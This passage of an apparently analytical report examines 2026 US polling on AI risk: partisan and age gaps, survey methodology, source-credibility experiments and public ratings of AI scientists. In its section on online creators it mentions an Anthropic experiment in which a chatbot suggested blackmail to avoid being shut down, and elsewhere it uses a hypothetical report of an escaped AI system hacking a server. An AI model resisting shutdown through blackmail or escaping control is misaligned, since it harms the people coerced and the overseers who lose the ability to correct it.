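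CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of September 16 to 18, found that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". But in another YouGov poll, which began on September 18, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties are unlikely to have split that quickly. Democrats were apparently more willing to give an answer as strong as "very serious".

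AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled adults from September 24 to 28 about the pace of AI development. According to Pointer, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was "too fast". Labow's summary for the pollster, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Most people in both parties wanted this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

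The most detailed party figures come from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The first four rows show the share who saw a high risk of each harm.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | Majority | 73% of all adults | Majority | Not given |
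| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 |
| Greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 |
| Human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% | 26 |

A month after Trump's remark, about a quarter of Republicans still saw a high risk of extinction, and most saw a high risk of hacking. The remark therefore persuaded few Republicans, if any, that AI is harmless.

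After the November elections, Sacred Heart University and the polling firm GreatBlue Research surveyed voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey about misleading political content made with AI. More than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). The poll shows that Republicans can be the more worried party when the harm is political deception, but it was regional, and that harm has little to do with losing control of AI.

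### Why the polls can't show what the remark did

The party gap was 5 points in YouGov's June poll, 12 in its July poll and 22 in AP-NORC's September poll, but these figures don't establish that Trump's remark split the parties. AP-NORC is a different pollster with its own question and sample, and whatever had already widened the gap by July may also have widened it afterwards.

Wording alone can produce such large differences that someone could arrange the four poll results below to show public fear rising or collapsing. In late September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's poll of late May, 22% agreed with the AI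 researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence.

Some of the polls also sample all adults, while others sample likely or registered voters. They sort respondents differently too. Pew counts people who lean toward a party with that party, Politico groups respondents by their 2024 vote, and ABC reports independents separately. Someone who leans Republican but is lukewarm about Trump counts as a Republican in one poll and an independent in another, and that person is probably less likely to adopt his views.

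Chance matters too. If a poll includes *n* Democrats and *n* Republicans, and the shares who are worried are *p*<sub>D</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub>, the standard error of the party gap is

√[*p*<sub>D</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>D</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>)/*n*].

With 500 people from each party and the July YouGov figures, this is about 3 points. The gap in one poll is then uncertain by about 6 points either way, and the change in the gap between two such polls by more than 8. Under these assumptions, YouGov's 7-point increase, from 5 points to 12, could be sampling error.

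Two pollsters each asked the same question before and after the remark. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times describes, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so the rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. These figures combine all respondents, so a fall among Republicans and a rise among Democrats could have canceled out.

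None of these polls interviewed the same people before and after the remark, which would have been a better test. The Annenberg panel came closest, but its last interviews were on July 19. If the center interviewed those people again, it could at least check whether Republicans who were worried in July had become less so, and whether any change was concentrated among Trump's firmest supporters. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

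Even a new round of the panel could not separate the effect of Trump's remark from the effects of the resignations, the calls for a slowdown and Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, because people heard about all of them in the same few weeks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A Republican who became less worried might have been influenced by Trump or reacting against Sanders.

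The polls show that Trump's remark didn't create the party gap. Democrats and Republicans were already 22 points apart on regulation in the summer, and they probably differed over the pace of AI too. Trump may have widened these gaps, or he may have said what many Republicans already thought.

### Gaps by age and gender

On some questions, age divides Americans more than party does. The table compares the party gap with the gap between the youngest and oldest groups in the same survey. In every row, Democrats and younger people were more worried.

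| Survey and question | Party gap (points) | Age gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025: AI is very or extremely risky for society | 2 | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026: AI will affect the country negatively | 5 | 17 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026: government has regulated AI too little | 22 | 4 |
| AP-NORC, as reported by Pointer, September 2026: AI is developing too fast | 22 | 10 |
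| ABC poll, as reported by The Pulse of NH, October 2026: AI is bad for society | 16 | 12 |

Age seems to matter more than party on questions about AI's general effects, and less on questions about the government's response. The ABC result is a partial exception, since party mattered slightly more there. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of age, because it uses the two most extreme age groups and, in some surveys, leaves out people in between. But in the Wisconsin survey, even the gap between women (51%) and men (45%) was three times the party gap.

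An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026 found a particularly large age gap among men. AI's net favorability was −44 among men aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50, compared with −41 among women aged 18 to 34 (Washington Times, 2026). Net favorability, like net trust, makes gaps look larger than plain percentages do, but younger men's views were still much closer to younger women's than to older men's.

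In a Fox News poll in early 2026, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Women and Democrats were also more likely to say so. An AP-NORC poll in September found the opposite age pattern, but it asked about AI's development rather than its use, and older people may find the spread of AI through daily life more disruptive. Young people's opinions could also have changed in the months between the polls.

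### Does trust in the news explain the gap?

On Pew's question, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, even though Democrats trusted the press far more in both years. If concern simply followed trust in the press, Democrats would have been much more worried, because they believe more of what the press reports.

The prediction did better in 2026, when Democrats were the more worried party on most questions, but it still fit independents badly. In Gallup's September 2026 figures, independents' trust in the media was about a third of the way from Republicans' to Democrats', so their belief in AI risk should be about a third of the way along too. In the ABC poll, they were almost two-thirds of the way along on extinction and slightly further on whether AI is bad for society. They were also two-thirds of the way along on YouGov's September question about very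 serious risks.

The age pattern also doesn't fit the idea that trust in the media drives concern about AI. Older Democrats trust the media much more than young Democrats do, and age makes little difference among Republicans. If trust drove concern, older Americans should be more worried overall, but they were less worried on most of the questions above.

Republican trust in the media rose sharply between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, but there is little sign of the expected rise in Republican belief in AI risk. The share of Republicans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 38% to 36% between Annenberg's two rounds, and YouGov found Republicans less worried about the pace of AI in July than in early June. Nobody knows in which months their trust recovered, so either comparison may cover the wrong period.

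The party gap in belief varies between harms, which is perhaps the best evidence against the simple prediction that it equals the gap in trust multiplied by *a* − *b*, the difference between a trusting and a distrusting person's chance of believing a story. That difference can't exceed 1, so Gallup's 28-point gap in trust can't produce more than a 28-point gap in belief. In the ABC poll, the gap on economic inequality was 30 points. The extra two points could be sampling error, but trust could account for a gap of that size only if distrustful people believed almost nothing they read. The gap on losing the ability to make decisions without AI was 13 points, which would require *a* − *b* to be less than a half. It is hard to see why Republicans would reject nearly everything the press says about AI and inequality but much less of what it says about AI and human judgment.

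These polls measure concern, and people can be worried about AI without having read any news about it. The polls are therefore evidence against trust in the press as the main cause of the party gap, though some people may still discount news because of its source. How much people have heard about AI could also matter. In Annenberg's summer round, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount, a difference too small to explain much of the gap on inequality or regulation.

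### What the parties disagree about

The gaps are largest where AI touches an issue that already divides the parties, such as inequality or the environment. In the summer, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told Annenberg that AI would have a negative effect on the environment. Common Dreams reports that in an Associated Press poll released in September, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, compared with roughly 4 in 10 Republicans. The share of Democrats was up from about half in 2025. Annenberg found gaps of only 9 points on personal privacy and on children's safety online.

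This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that AI divided state legislators more when it fell into an existing partisan dispute. It also fits the identity-protective view. But a Republican who thinks people worry too much about inequality in general could sincerely think the same about AI and inequality, without feeling any pressure from other Republicans.

Agreement that a risk exists can also hide disagreement about its size. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve within each party, and the average Democrat is half a standard deviation more worried than the average Republican. A question that half the public says yes to would show a party gap of about 20 points, while a question that requires so little worry that 93% say yes would show a gap of only about 7 points, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

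Some of the bipartisan agreement in these polls probably comes about this way. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should stay under human control, or that safety comes before innovation, without giving anything up. The parties diverge on whether the risk is very serious, whether AI is developing too fast and whether the government should do more. Different thresholds can't explain everything, though. In the ABC poll, more than half of all adults saw a high risk of greater inequality and about six in ten saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, yet the partisan gap on inequality was more than twice the gap on decision-making.

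Voters have not clearly decided which party is better on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. The difference may come partly from the answers each poll offered. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party, 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. If worrying about AI had become a firm sign of being a Democrat, fewer people would probably have answered "neither".

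Republicans and Democrats differ more over competition with China than over whether AI is dangerous. In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries like China is highly important. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the Politico poll, where Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead even though most people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A Republican may therefore oppose a pause because he thinks China would use it to catch up, rather than because he doubts the warnings.

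Most Americans still choose caution when pollsters ask them to weigh it against staying ahead in AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. Majorities of both parties favored caution, though support was stronger among Democrats. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of adults thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the reverse.

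## Do people mark down AI stories because of the outlet or speaker?

Polls can't show whether a Republican would have found the report of the escaped AI system more believable on Fox News than in the Times. No published experiment seems to have attributed the same story about AI risk to different outlets or speakers and reported the results by party. The closest experiments test either partisan outlets on other topics or nonpartisan sources on AI.

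### Fox News, MSNBC and "AI News"

Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,011 Americans in September 2024. This kind of experiment asks people to choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice. Participants saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts, with headlines based on real news. The posts varied in five ways:

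- the outlet, which was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News" that supposedly used no human staff
- the author, which was a named journalist, an AI or nobody
- which party the headline favored, if either
- the issue
- the number of likes, comments and shares

Half of the participants picked the post they found more trustworthy in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read. If outlets made no difference, people would have picked each outlet's posts about half the time.

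| Outlet | Picked as more trustworthy | Picked to read |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own side (Fox News for Republicans, MSNBC for Democrats) | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| The other side | 40% | 42% |

These figures overstate the effect of the outlet's name. The same headline could appear under different outlets, but the researchers never paired Fox News with a pro-Democratic headline or MSNBC with a pro-Republican one, because such posts would have looked odd. As a result, outlets from a participant's own side carried friendlier headlines on average. After adjusting for this and the other features, Zoizner and colleagues found that own-side outlets scored 15 points higher than AI News on trust and 8 points higher on reading. Outlets from the other side did not differ significantly from AI News. The adjusted gap between own-side and other-side outlets was about 16 points on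 trust, rather than 24, and about 11 on reading.

The pattern was the same for topics that people in an earlier test had rated as highly polarizing (abortion and immigration) and topics they had not (veterans and infrastructure). This is relevant to AI risk, which only partly divides the parties. If people preferred their own side's outlets only when their group had a position to defend, the preference should have been weaker for infrastructure. But headlines about veterans or infrastructure could also favor a party, so these posts were not free of politics.

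Strong partisans behaved much like weak ones, and people who trusted the media in general behaved much like those who did not. The second result is another reason to doubt that polls on general trust in the media predict how people will respond to a particular story.

A person can trust one post more than another and still believe both. Someone who thinks a Fox News headline is 90% likely to be true and an MSNBC headline 85% likely will pick Fox News every time. A 16-point gap in choices could therefore come from a much smaller gap in belief. In an experiment described in *Can AI become Walter Cronkite?*, which measured credibility more directly, people rated a story as less credible the further its outlet's politics were from their own.

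The results for AI authors also suggest that people can trust an author less without being less persuaded. Participants in the conjoint experiment were 11 points less likely to trust a post by an AI than one by a journalist. But Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling a policy message as AI-written did not significantly reduce its effect on people's views.

### A scientist or a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source cited for claims about AI. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts reported that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The other two reported that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. For each claim, one text cited a scientist or scientific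 study and the other cited a news article.

Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how much each version changed the average rating compared with reading nothing.

| Message | Citing a scientist or study | Citing a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI can harm the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

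The content made a large difference, but the messenger made almost none. The researchers measured many outcomes, including views on regulation and subsidies, and the messenger significantly affected only people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. With so many outcomes, that one result could easily be due to chance.

However, this is weak evidence about partisan distrust. The text cited "a recent news article" without naming an outlet, and a Republican who distrusts the Times may not distrust an unnamed article that reports a scientist's figures. The questionnaire also had no question about party, so opposite reactions among Democrats and Republicans could have canceled each other out.

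The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues could also have missed a moderate drop in persuasiveness. The refrigerator result implies a margin of error of about 8 points for the difference between the two messengers. If the result for the environment question was about as precise, the warning could have been a fifth less persuasive from the news than from a scientist without the experiment detecting it.

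### The pope, a senator and an investor

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life, surveyed almost 6,200 American voters about AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports how many agreed with statements by five public figures.

| Speaker | What the statement says | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
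| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies | AI may be the best thing our civilization has created | 32% |

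*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, the Institute for Family Studies' summary of its survey, highlights that voters agreed more with statements by the pope and Hawley than with those by Andreessen. The survey did not show participants who had made the statements, so this result does not rank how much they trust the three men. Participants could have reacted to the speaker only if they recognized the words.

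The statements also make very different claims. People can more easily agree that engineers should have a conscience than that developing AI is a "moral obligation", as Andreessen's statement goes on to say. To measure the effect of the pope's name, researchers would have to attach it to the same sentence for a random half of the participants. The survey suggests which arguments appeal to voters when they don't know the source.

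The institute, which chose the five quotations, has also publicly warned against preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word their questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favor of AI.

A second part of the survey did vary a party label. Each participant considered one hypothetical candidate for Congress, whose party and position on AI the researchers assigned at random, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates of their own party who would make AI companies liable for harming children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, both groups reacted badly to Republicans who supported preemption.

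A Republican label evidently did not make preemption popular with Republicans in these states. But the positions were policy demands rather than claims about what AI can do. How people say they would vote is also a poor guide to what they believe, because a Trump voter could agree with everything a Democrat said about AI and still not vote for a Democrat.

### The missing experiment

The closest test seems to be a representative American survey in Mitts and Raviv's (2024) *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They randomly varied what a media message said about AI and who delivered it. The messages concerned racial bias in automated decisions, job losses and the social effects of chatbots. Their abstract doesn't give results, and the survey measured support for regulating AI rather than belief in the message.

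Experiments with a single source can show only how people respond to the content. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, which used fictitious political statements, a pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who had been optimistic about these technologies reacted more to the pessimistic statement than others did. Their views may have had further to shift, but the conflict with those views did not lead them to dismiss the warning. Nobody knows whether they would have reacted the same way if the statement had come from the other party.

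Other studies change the source and the content together. *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study that showed 500 American and Dutch people media items about AI and human extinction. The share who became more aware of the danger ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the type of item, but the items made different arguments, so the outlets' names may not have affected the result. Focus groups have a similar problem. Still, in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from AI company leaders were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, which hints that the speaker matters.

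| Test | About AI? | Same message from different sources? | Sources with a political side? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoizner and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Which post people trust more or would read |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes, its effect on the environment | Yes | No | Belief and policy views |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No, economics | One chatbot, described in different ways | Yes | Belief |
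| Toscano and Stone, statements | Yes | No | Names hidden | Agreement |
| Toscano and Stone, candidates | Yes, AI policy | Yes | Yes | Stated effect on vote |
| Mitts and Raviv | Yes, present harms | Yes | Not specified | Support for regulation |

Cost may be one reason why the right experiment is missing. Suppose a report raises concern about AI by 5 percentage points when it comes from a trusted outlet, which is about the effect Coppock usually finds. Suppose also that a distrusted outlet's name makes it 28% less persuasive, as the strongest warning about bias did in the chatbot experiment. The two versions would then differ by only 1.4 points. If about half of people say yes to the question, the number who must read each version to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* is roughly

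*n* = 3.9/*d*².

With *d* = 0.014, that is about 20,000 people from one party for each version.

The discount would be much easier to detect with a specific technical claim that people had not heard before. If a report from a trusted source raised belief in a particular break-in by 40 points, the same 28% discount would reduce that gain by about 11 points, and a study could detect it with about 300 people per version. Researchers who want to know whether Republicans discount the Times should therefore ask people whether they believe the break-in happened, rather than how worried they are about AI.

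### Do Democrats and Republicans hear different news?

Supporters of different parties could form different views of AI without discounting any source, because their preferred outlets might tell them different things. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere) compared 7,840 articles about AI from 2019 to 2021 and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about it than conservative-leaning ones. According to PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023), the liberal outlets included The New York Times and The Guardian, and the conservative ones included The Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail.

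The difference seemed to come largely from concern in liberal outlets that AI would magnify racial and gender bias. Coverage also became more negative after the death of George Floyd in May 2020, which drew attention to racism. The researchers measured tone by the balance of positive and negative emotional words, which is crude because an article praising an AI system that detects deadly cancers would contain plenty of negative words.

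Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, the opposite of what we would expect if readers had simply absorbed the tone of their preferred outlets. Perhaps the tone of these articles had little effect on public opinion, or Republicans' worries came from somewhere else. The articles also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about coverage today.

A more recent paper, *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026), examined one outlet from each group, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. It found that their coverage of generative AI most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. Both newspapers have an elite readership, so this is little help in judging what a regular viewer of Fox News or listener to Steve Bannon hears.

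Conservative outlets carry warnings about AI. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published Hawley's statement under a headline about AI threatening the working man, and the Institute for Family Studies took the statement from there. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds wanted a new federal agency to monitor AI and wanted the government to test whether AI models are safe. In September 2026, Blaze Media covered a poll in which most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

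Bannon and Bernie Sanders had been on the same side before their appearance together that month. By April, both had endorsed a declaration on AI, as had the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the left-wing consumer advocate Ralph Nader, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Its priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and holding AI companies accountable. Labor unions and a conservative think tank signed too. Not all of these supporters fear that AI will cause human extinction, and some may have signed because they dislike the power of technology companies.

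A Republican who discounts everything in the Times can therefore hear a similar warning from someone he trusts, but he can also hear the opposite from his own side. After leaving the White House, Sacks blamed what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A few examples can't show which message conservative audiences hear more often. Finding that out would require counting the stories on Fox News, talk radio and popular podcasts.

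### Paying online creators

Americans' top sources of information about AI included social media and science communicators as well as traditional news, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

Campaigners have started paying for coverage of AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects on AI safety by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators and required 60% of their output during that time to deal with AI's effects on society. One had made videos about novels, and others had been climate activists.

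ControlAI, a British nonprofit, shows why campaigners want to work with creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One video it paid a creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science series, received 1.8 million. Established creators already have large audiences, so most of this difference probably has nothing to do with whom people believe.

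A story's title also affects how many people see it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail further down in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Viewers who later read the paper and thought the title was exaggerated might reasonably trust his next video less.

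Creators may reach people in both parties who avoid political news, because a science channel or a series of career tips has no obvious political side. That advantage could disappear if viewers learn that a campaign paid for a video, since on the inference account they should then find its warning less convincing. But sponsors do not always control what creators think. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it is "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone.

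The campaigners may also be spending money on the danger that moves people least. Marketing specialists at the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction below job losses and damage to human relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar result from a test of messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Some of the sponsored creators cover jobs. If it is hard to make anyone worry about extinction, Republicans' low concern about it may have little to do with their distrust of the messenger.

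### Media habits and trust in those who run AI

*In AI We Trust*, a survey study by Yang, Krause and colleagues, suggests that liberals and conservatives may draw different conclusions from the news they follow. The researchers asked a nationally representative sample of American adults how much they trusted key actors to manage AI responsibly. People with more trust supported AI more, partly because they saw greater benefits and smaller risks. The link between media habits and trust differed significantly between liberals and conservatives, as did the link between trust and support for AI. The researchers conclude that Americans are beginning to interpret information about AI according to their politics.

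That is one possible reading, but liberals and conservatives also follow different outlets, so even people who say they watch the same amount of news may have seen quite different stories. Media use may also not be the main influence on opinion. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that trust best predicted their opinions of AI, followed by how they cope with the threat they think AI poses, and then by their media use.

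Neither survey assigned people their news sources, so neither can show cause and effect. A conservative might lose trust in AI companies because of what Bannon says about them, or he might listen to Bannon because he already distrusted the companies.

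## Does distrust reach technical claims about AI?

Suppose the Times's story about the escaped AI system quotes a safety researcher who examined the server logs. A Republican reader might doubt the reporter, who could have exaggerated what the researcher told her. He might believe the reporter but doubt the researcher, who might benefit from making AI look dangerous. Or he might think both are honest and still doubt the finding, perhaps because a human hacker could have produced the same logs. Polls about trust in the press measure only doubts about the reporter.

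Doubt about the Times and doubt about the researcher call for different remedies. If a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the Times reported the researcher faithfully and a 90% chance that the researcher is right, the story has about a 54% chance of being right. Reading the researcher's own report raises this to 90%. A reader who gives the Times 90% and the researcher 60% also starts at 54%, but reading the report raises this only to 60%.

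*A four-level model of political polarization over science*, a study of ten European countries, also treats disputes over specific scientific claims as a separate level of disagreement. It cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which liberals and conservatives were equally biased against information that contradicted their views. Democrats may therefore be as likely as Republicans to reject an unwelcome finding about AI, such as evidence that a new system is safe.

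Most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's interest, though fewer do than before the pandemic (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans’ confidence in scientists*). Democrats now trust scientists substantially more than Republicans do, though fifty years ago Republicans trusted them more (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026, *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*). If the same divide applies to AI researchers, taking the Times out of the story would do little to persuade Republicans.

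### How Americans rate AI scientists

The best evidence on this comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked a nationally representative panel of American adults about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each survey had 1,538 to 1,716 respondents, but only half rated climate scientists or AI scientists, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024), so each of those scores is probably based on about 800 people.

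People answered 13 questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5, about five qualities:

- credibility: whether the scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share the respondent's values
- prudence: whether they feel superior to others, create unintended consequences, or cut corners to get grants and publish
- lack of bias: whether they give the public unbiased conclusions and can overcome human and political biases
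- self-correction: how often peer review catches mistakes, and how often scientists take responsibility for mistakes and act to prevent fraud
- benefit: whether their findings have helped the country and people like the respondent

The table shows average scores on six of the questions. Higher scores are always more favorable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people expect many of them.

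| Question | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Unbiased conclusions | 3.31 | 3.24 | 2.79 |
| Peer review catches mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI scientists had the worst ratings overall, and their lowest score in both years was for unintended consequences. Walter and colleagues think this question accounts for the overall difference. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52).

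AI scientists did better on the questions that matter most for technical claims. They were only 0.26 points behind scientists in general on competence, and people thought peer review caught mistakes in AI research as often as in climate research. In terms of Young and de-Wit's model, people seem to see AI scientists as nearly as expert as other scientists but more biased. A low score for unintended consequences doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust warnings about AI, because someone who thinks AI research "replaces older problems with new ones" already agrees with part of what safety researchers say.

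Liberals rated all three kinds of scientist more favorably than conservatives did, but the difference was much smaller for AI.

| Group rated | Gap between liberals and conservatives (points) | Variation explained by ideology | Variation explained by ideology and media use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists, 2023 | 1.32 | 31% | 49% |
| Scientists in general, 2024 | 0.85 | 20% | 35% |
| Scientists in general, 2025 | 0.85 | 17% | 38% |
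| AI scientists, 2024 | 0.48 | 7% | 17% |
| AI scientists, 2025 | 0.28 | 2% | 7% |

The variation explained is the share of the differences between people's scores that their ideology, alone or together with their media use, can predict. The 31% for climate scientists corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and the 2% for AI scientists to about 0.14. Someone who knew only an American's politics could have made a decent guess at her opinion of climate scientists, but not of AI scientists.

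Media habits also did little to predict ratings of AI scientists. People who watched more Fox News gave climate scientists and scientists in general lower ratings, but Fox viewing had no significant link with ratings of AI scientists in 2025. Walter and colleagues had measured media habits in March 2023, almost two years earlier, and some people had probably changed what they watched. That can't be the main reason for the weak link, because the same 2023 data still predicted the 2025 ratings of scientists in general quite well.

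The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025 gives another reason to doubt that distrust of science leads people to dismiss AI risk. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how much authority they gave science, based on their trust in it as a source of knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and confidence that it benefits society. Among those who gave it the least authority, 53% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of those who gave it the most. Some people may worry about AI because they distrust the scientists building it.

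### Why these ratings may not apply to warnings in 2026

Walter and colleagues' last survey was in February 2025, before the public warnings from AI researchers and Trump's "hoax" remark in September 2026. Public opinion on AI has since changed. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Most of the change since 2023 came from the ideological extremes, with concern rising from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and falling by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Liberals might now rate AI scientists lower than conservatives do, which would reverse the small gap found in 2025.

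No survey seems to have repeated the questions about AI scientists in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) uses the same 13 questions, but its published results cover only vaccine scientists and scientists in general. The center's two surveys on AI that year covered AI's effects and regulation, not the people who study it. The 2025 ratings could easily be out of date. In the center's surveys, the share of Americans who called scientists in general trustworthy fell from 67% in February 2023 to 55% in February 2026.

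"Scientists working on artificial intelligence" is also vague. Some respondents may have pictured a university professor and others an engineer at OpenAI, but probably few thought of a safety researcher who tests systems for dangerous behavior. In a June 2026 survey, 54% of Americans had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). In the same survey, 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans trust AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, among others, for guidance on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody.

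Much of the evidence about AI incidents comes from AI companies, and trust in these companies has begun to divide by party, with Republicans trusting them more. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). A Democrat who thinks OpenAI hides its problems may not believe it when it calls a new system safe, but she should still believe it when it admits to having had a break-in.

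More fundamentally, Walter and colleagues asked people what they thought of scientists, not whether they believed any particular finding. Someone could rate AI scientists 2 for trustworthiness and still accept that one of their systems had hacked a server.

### How a scientific source can lose trust

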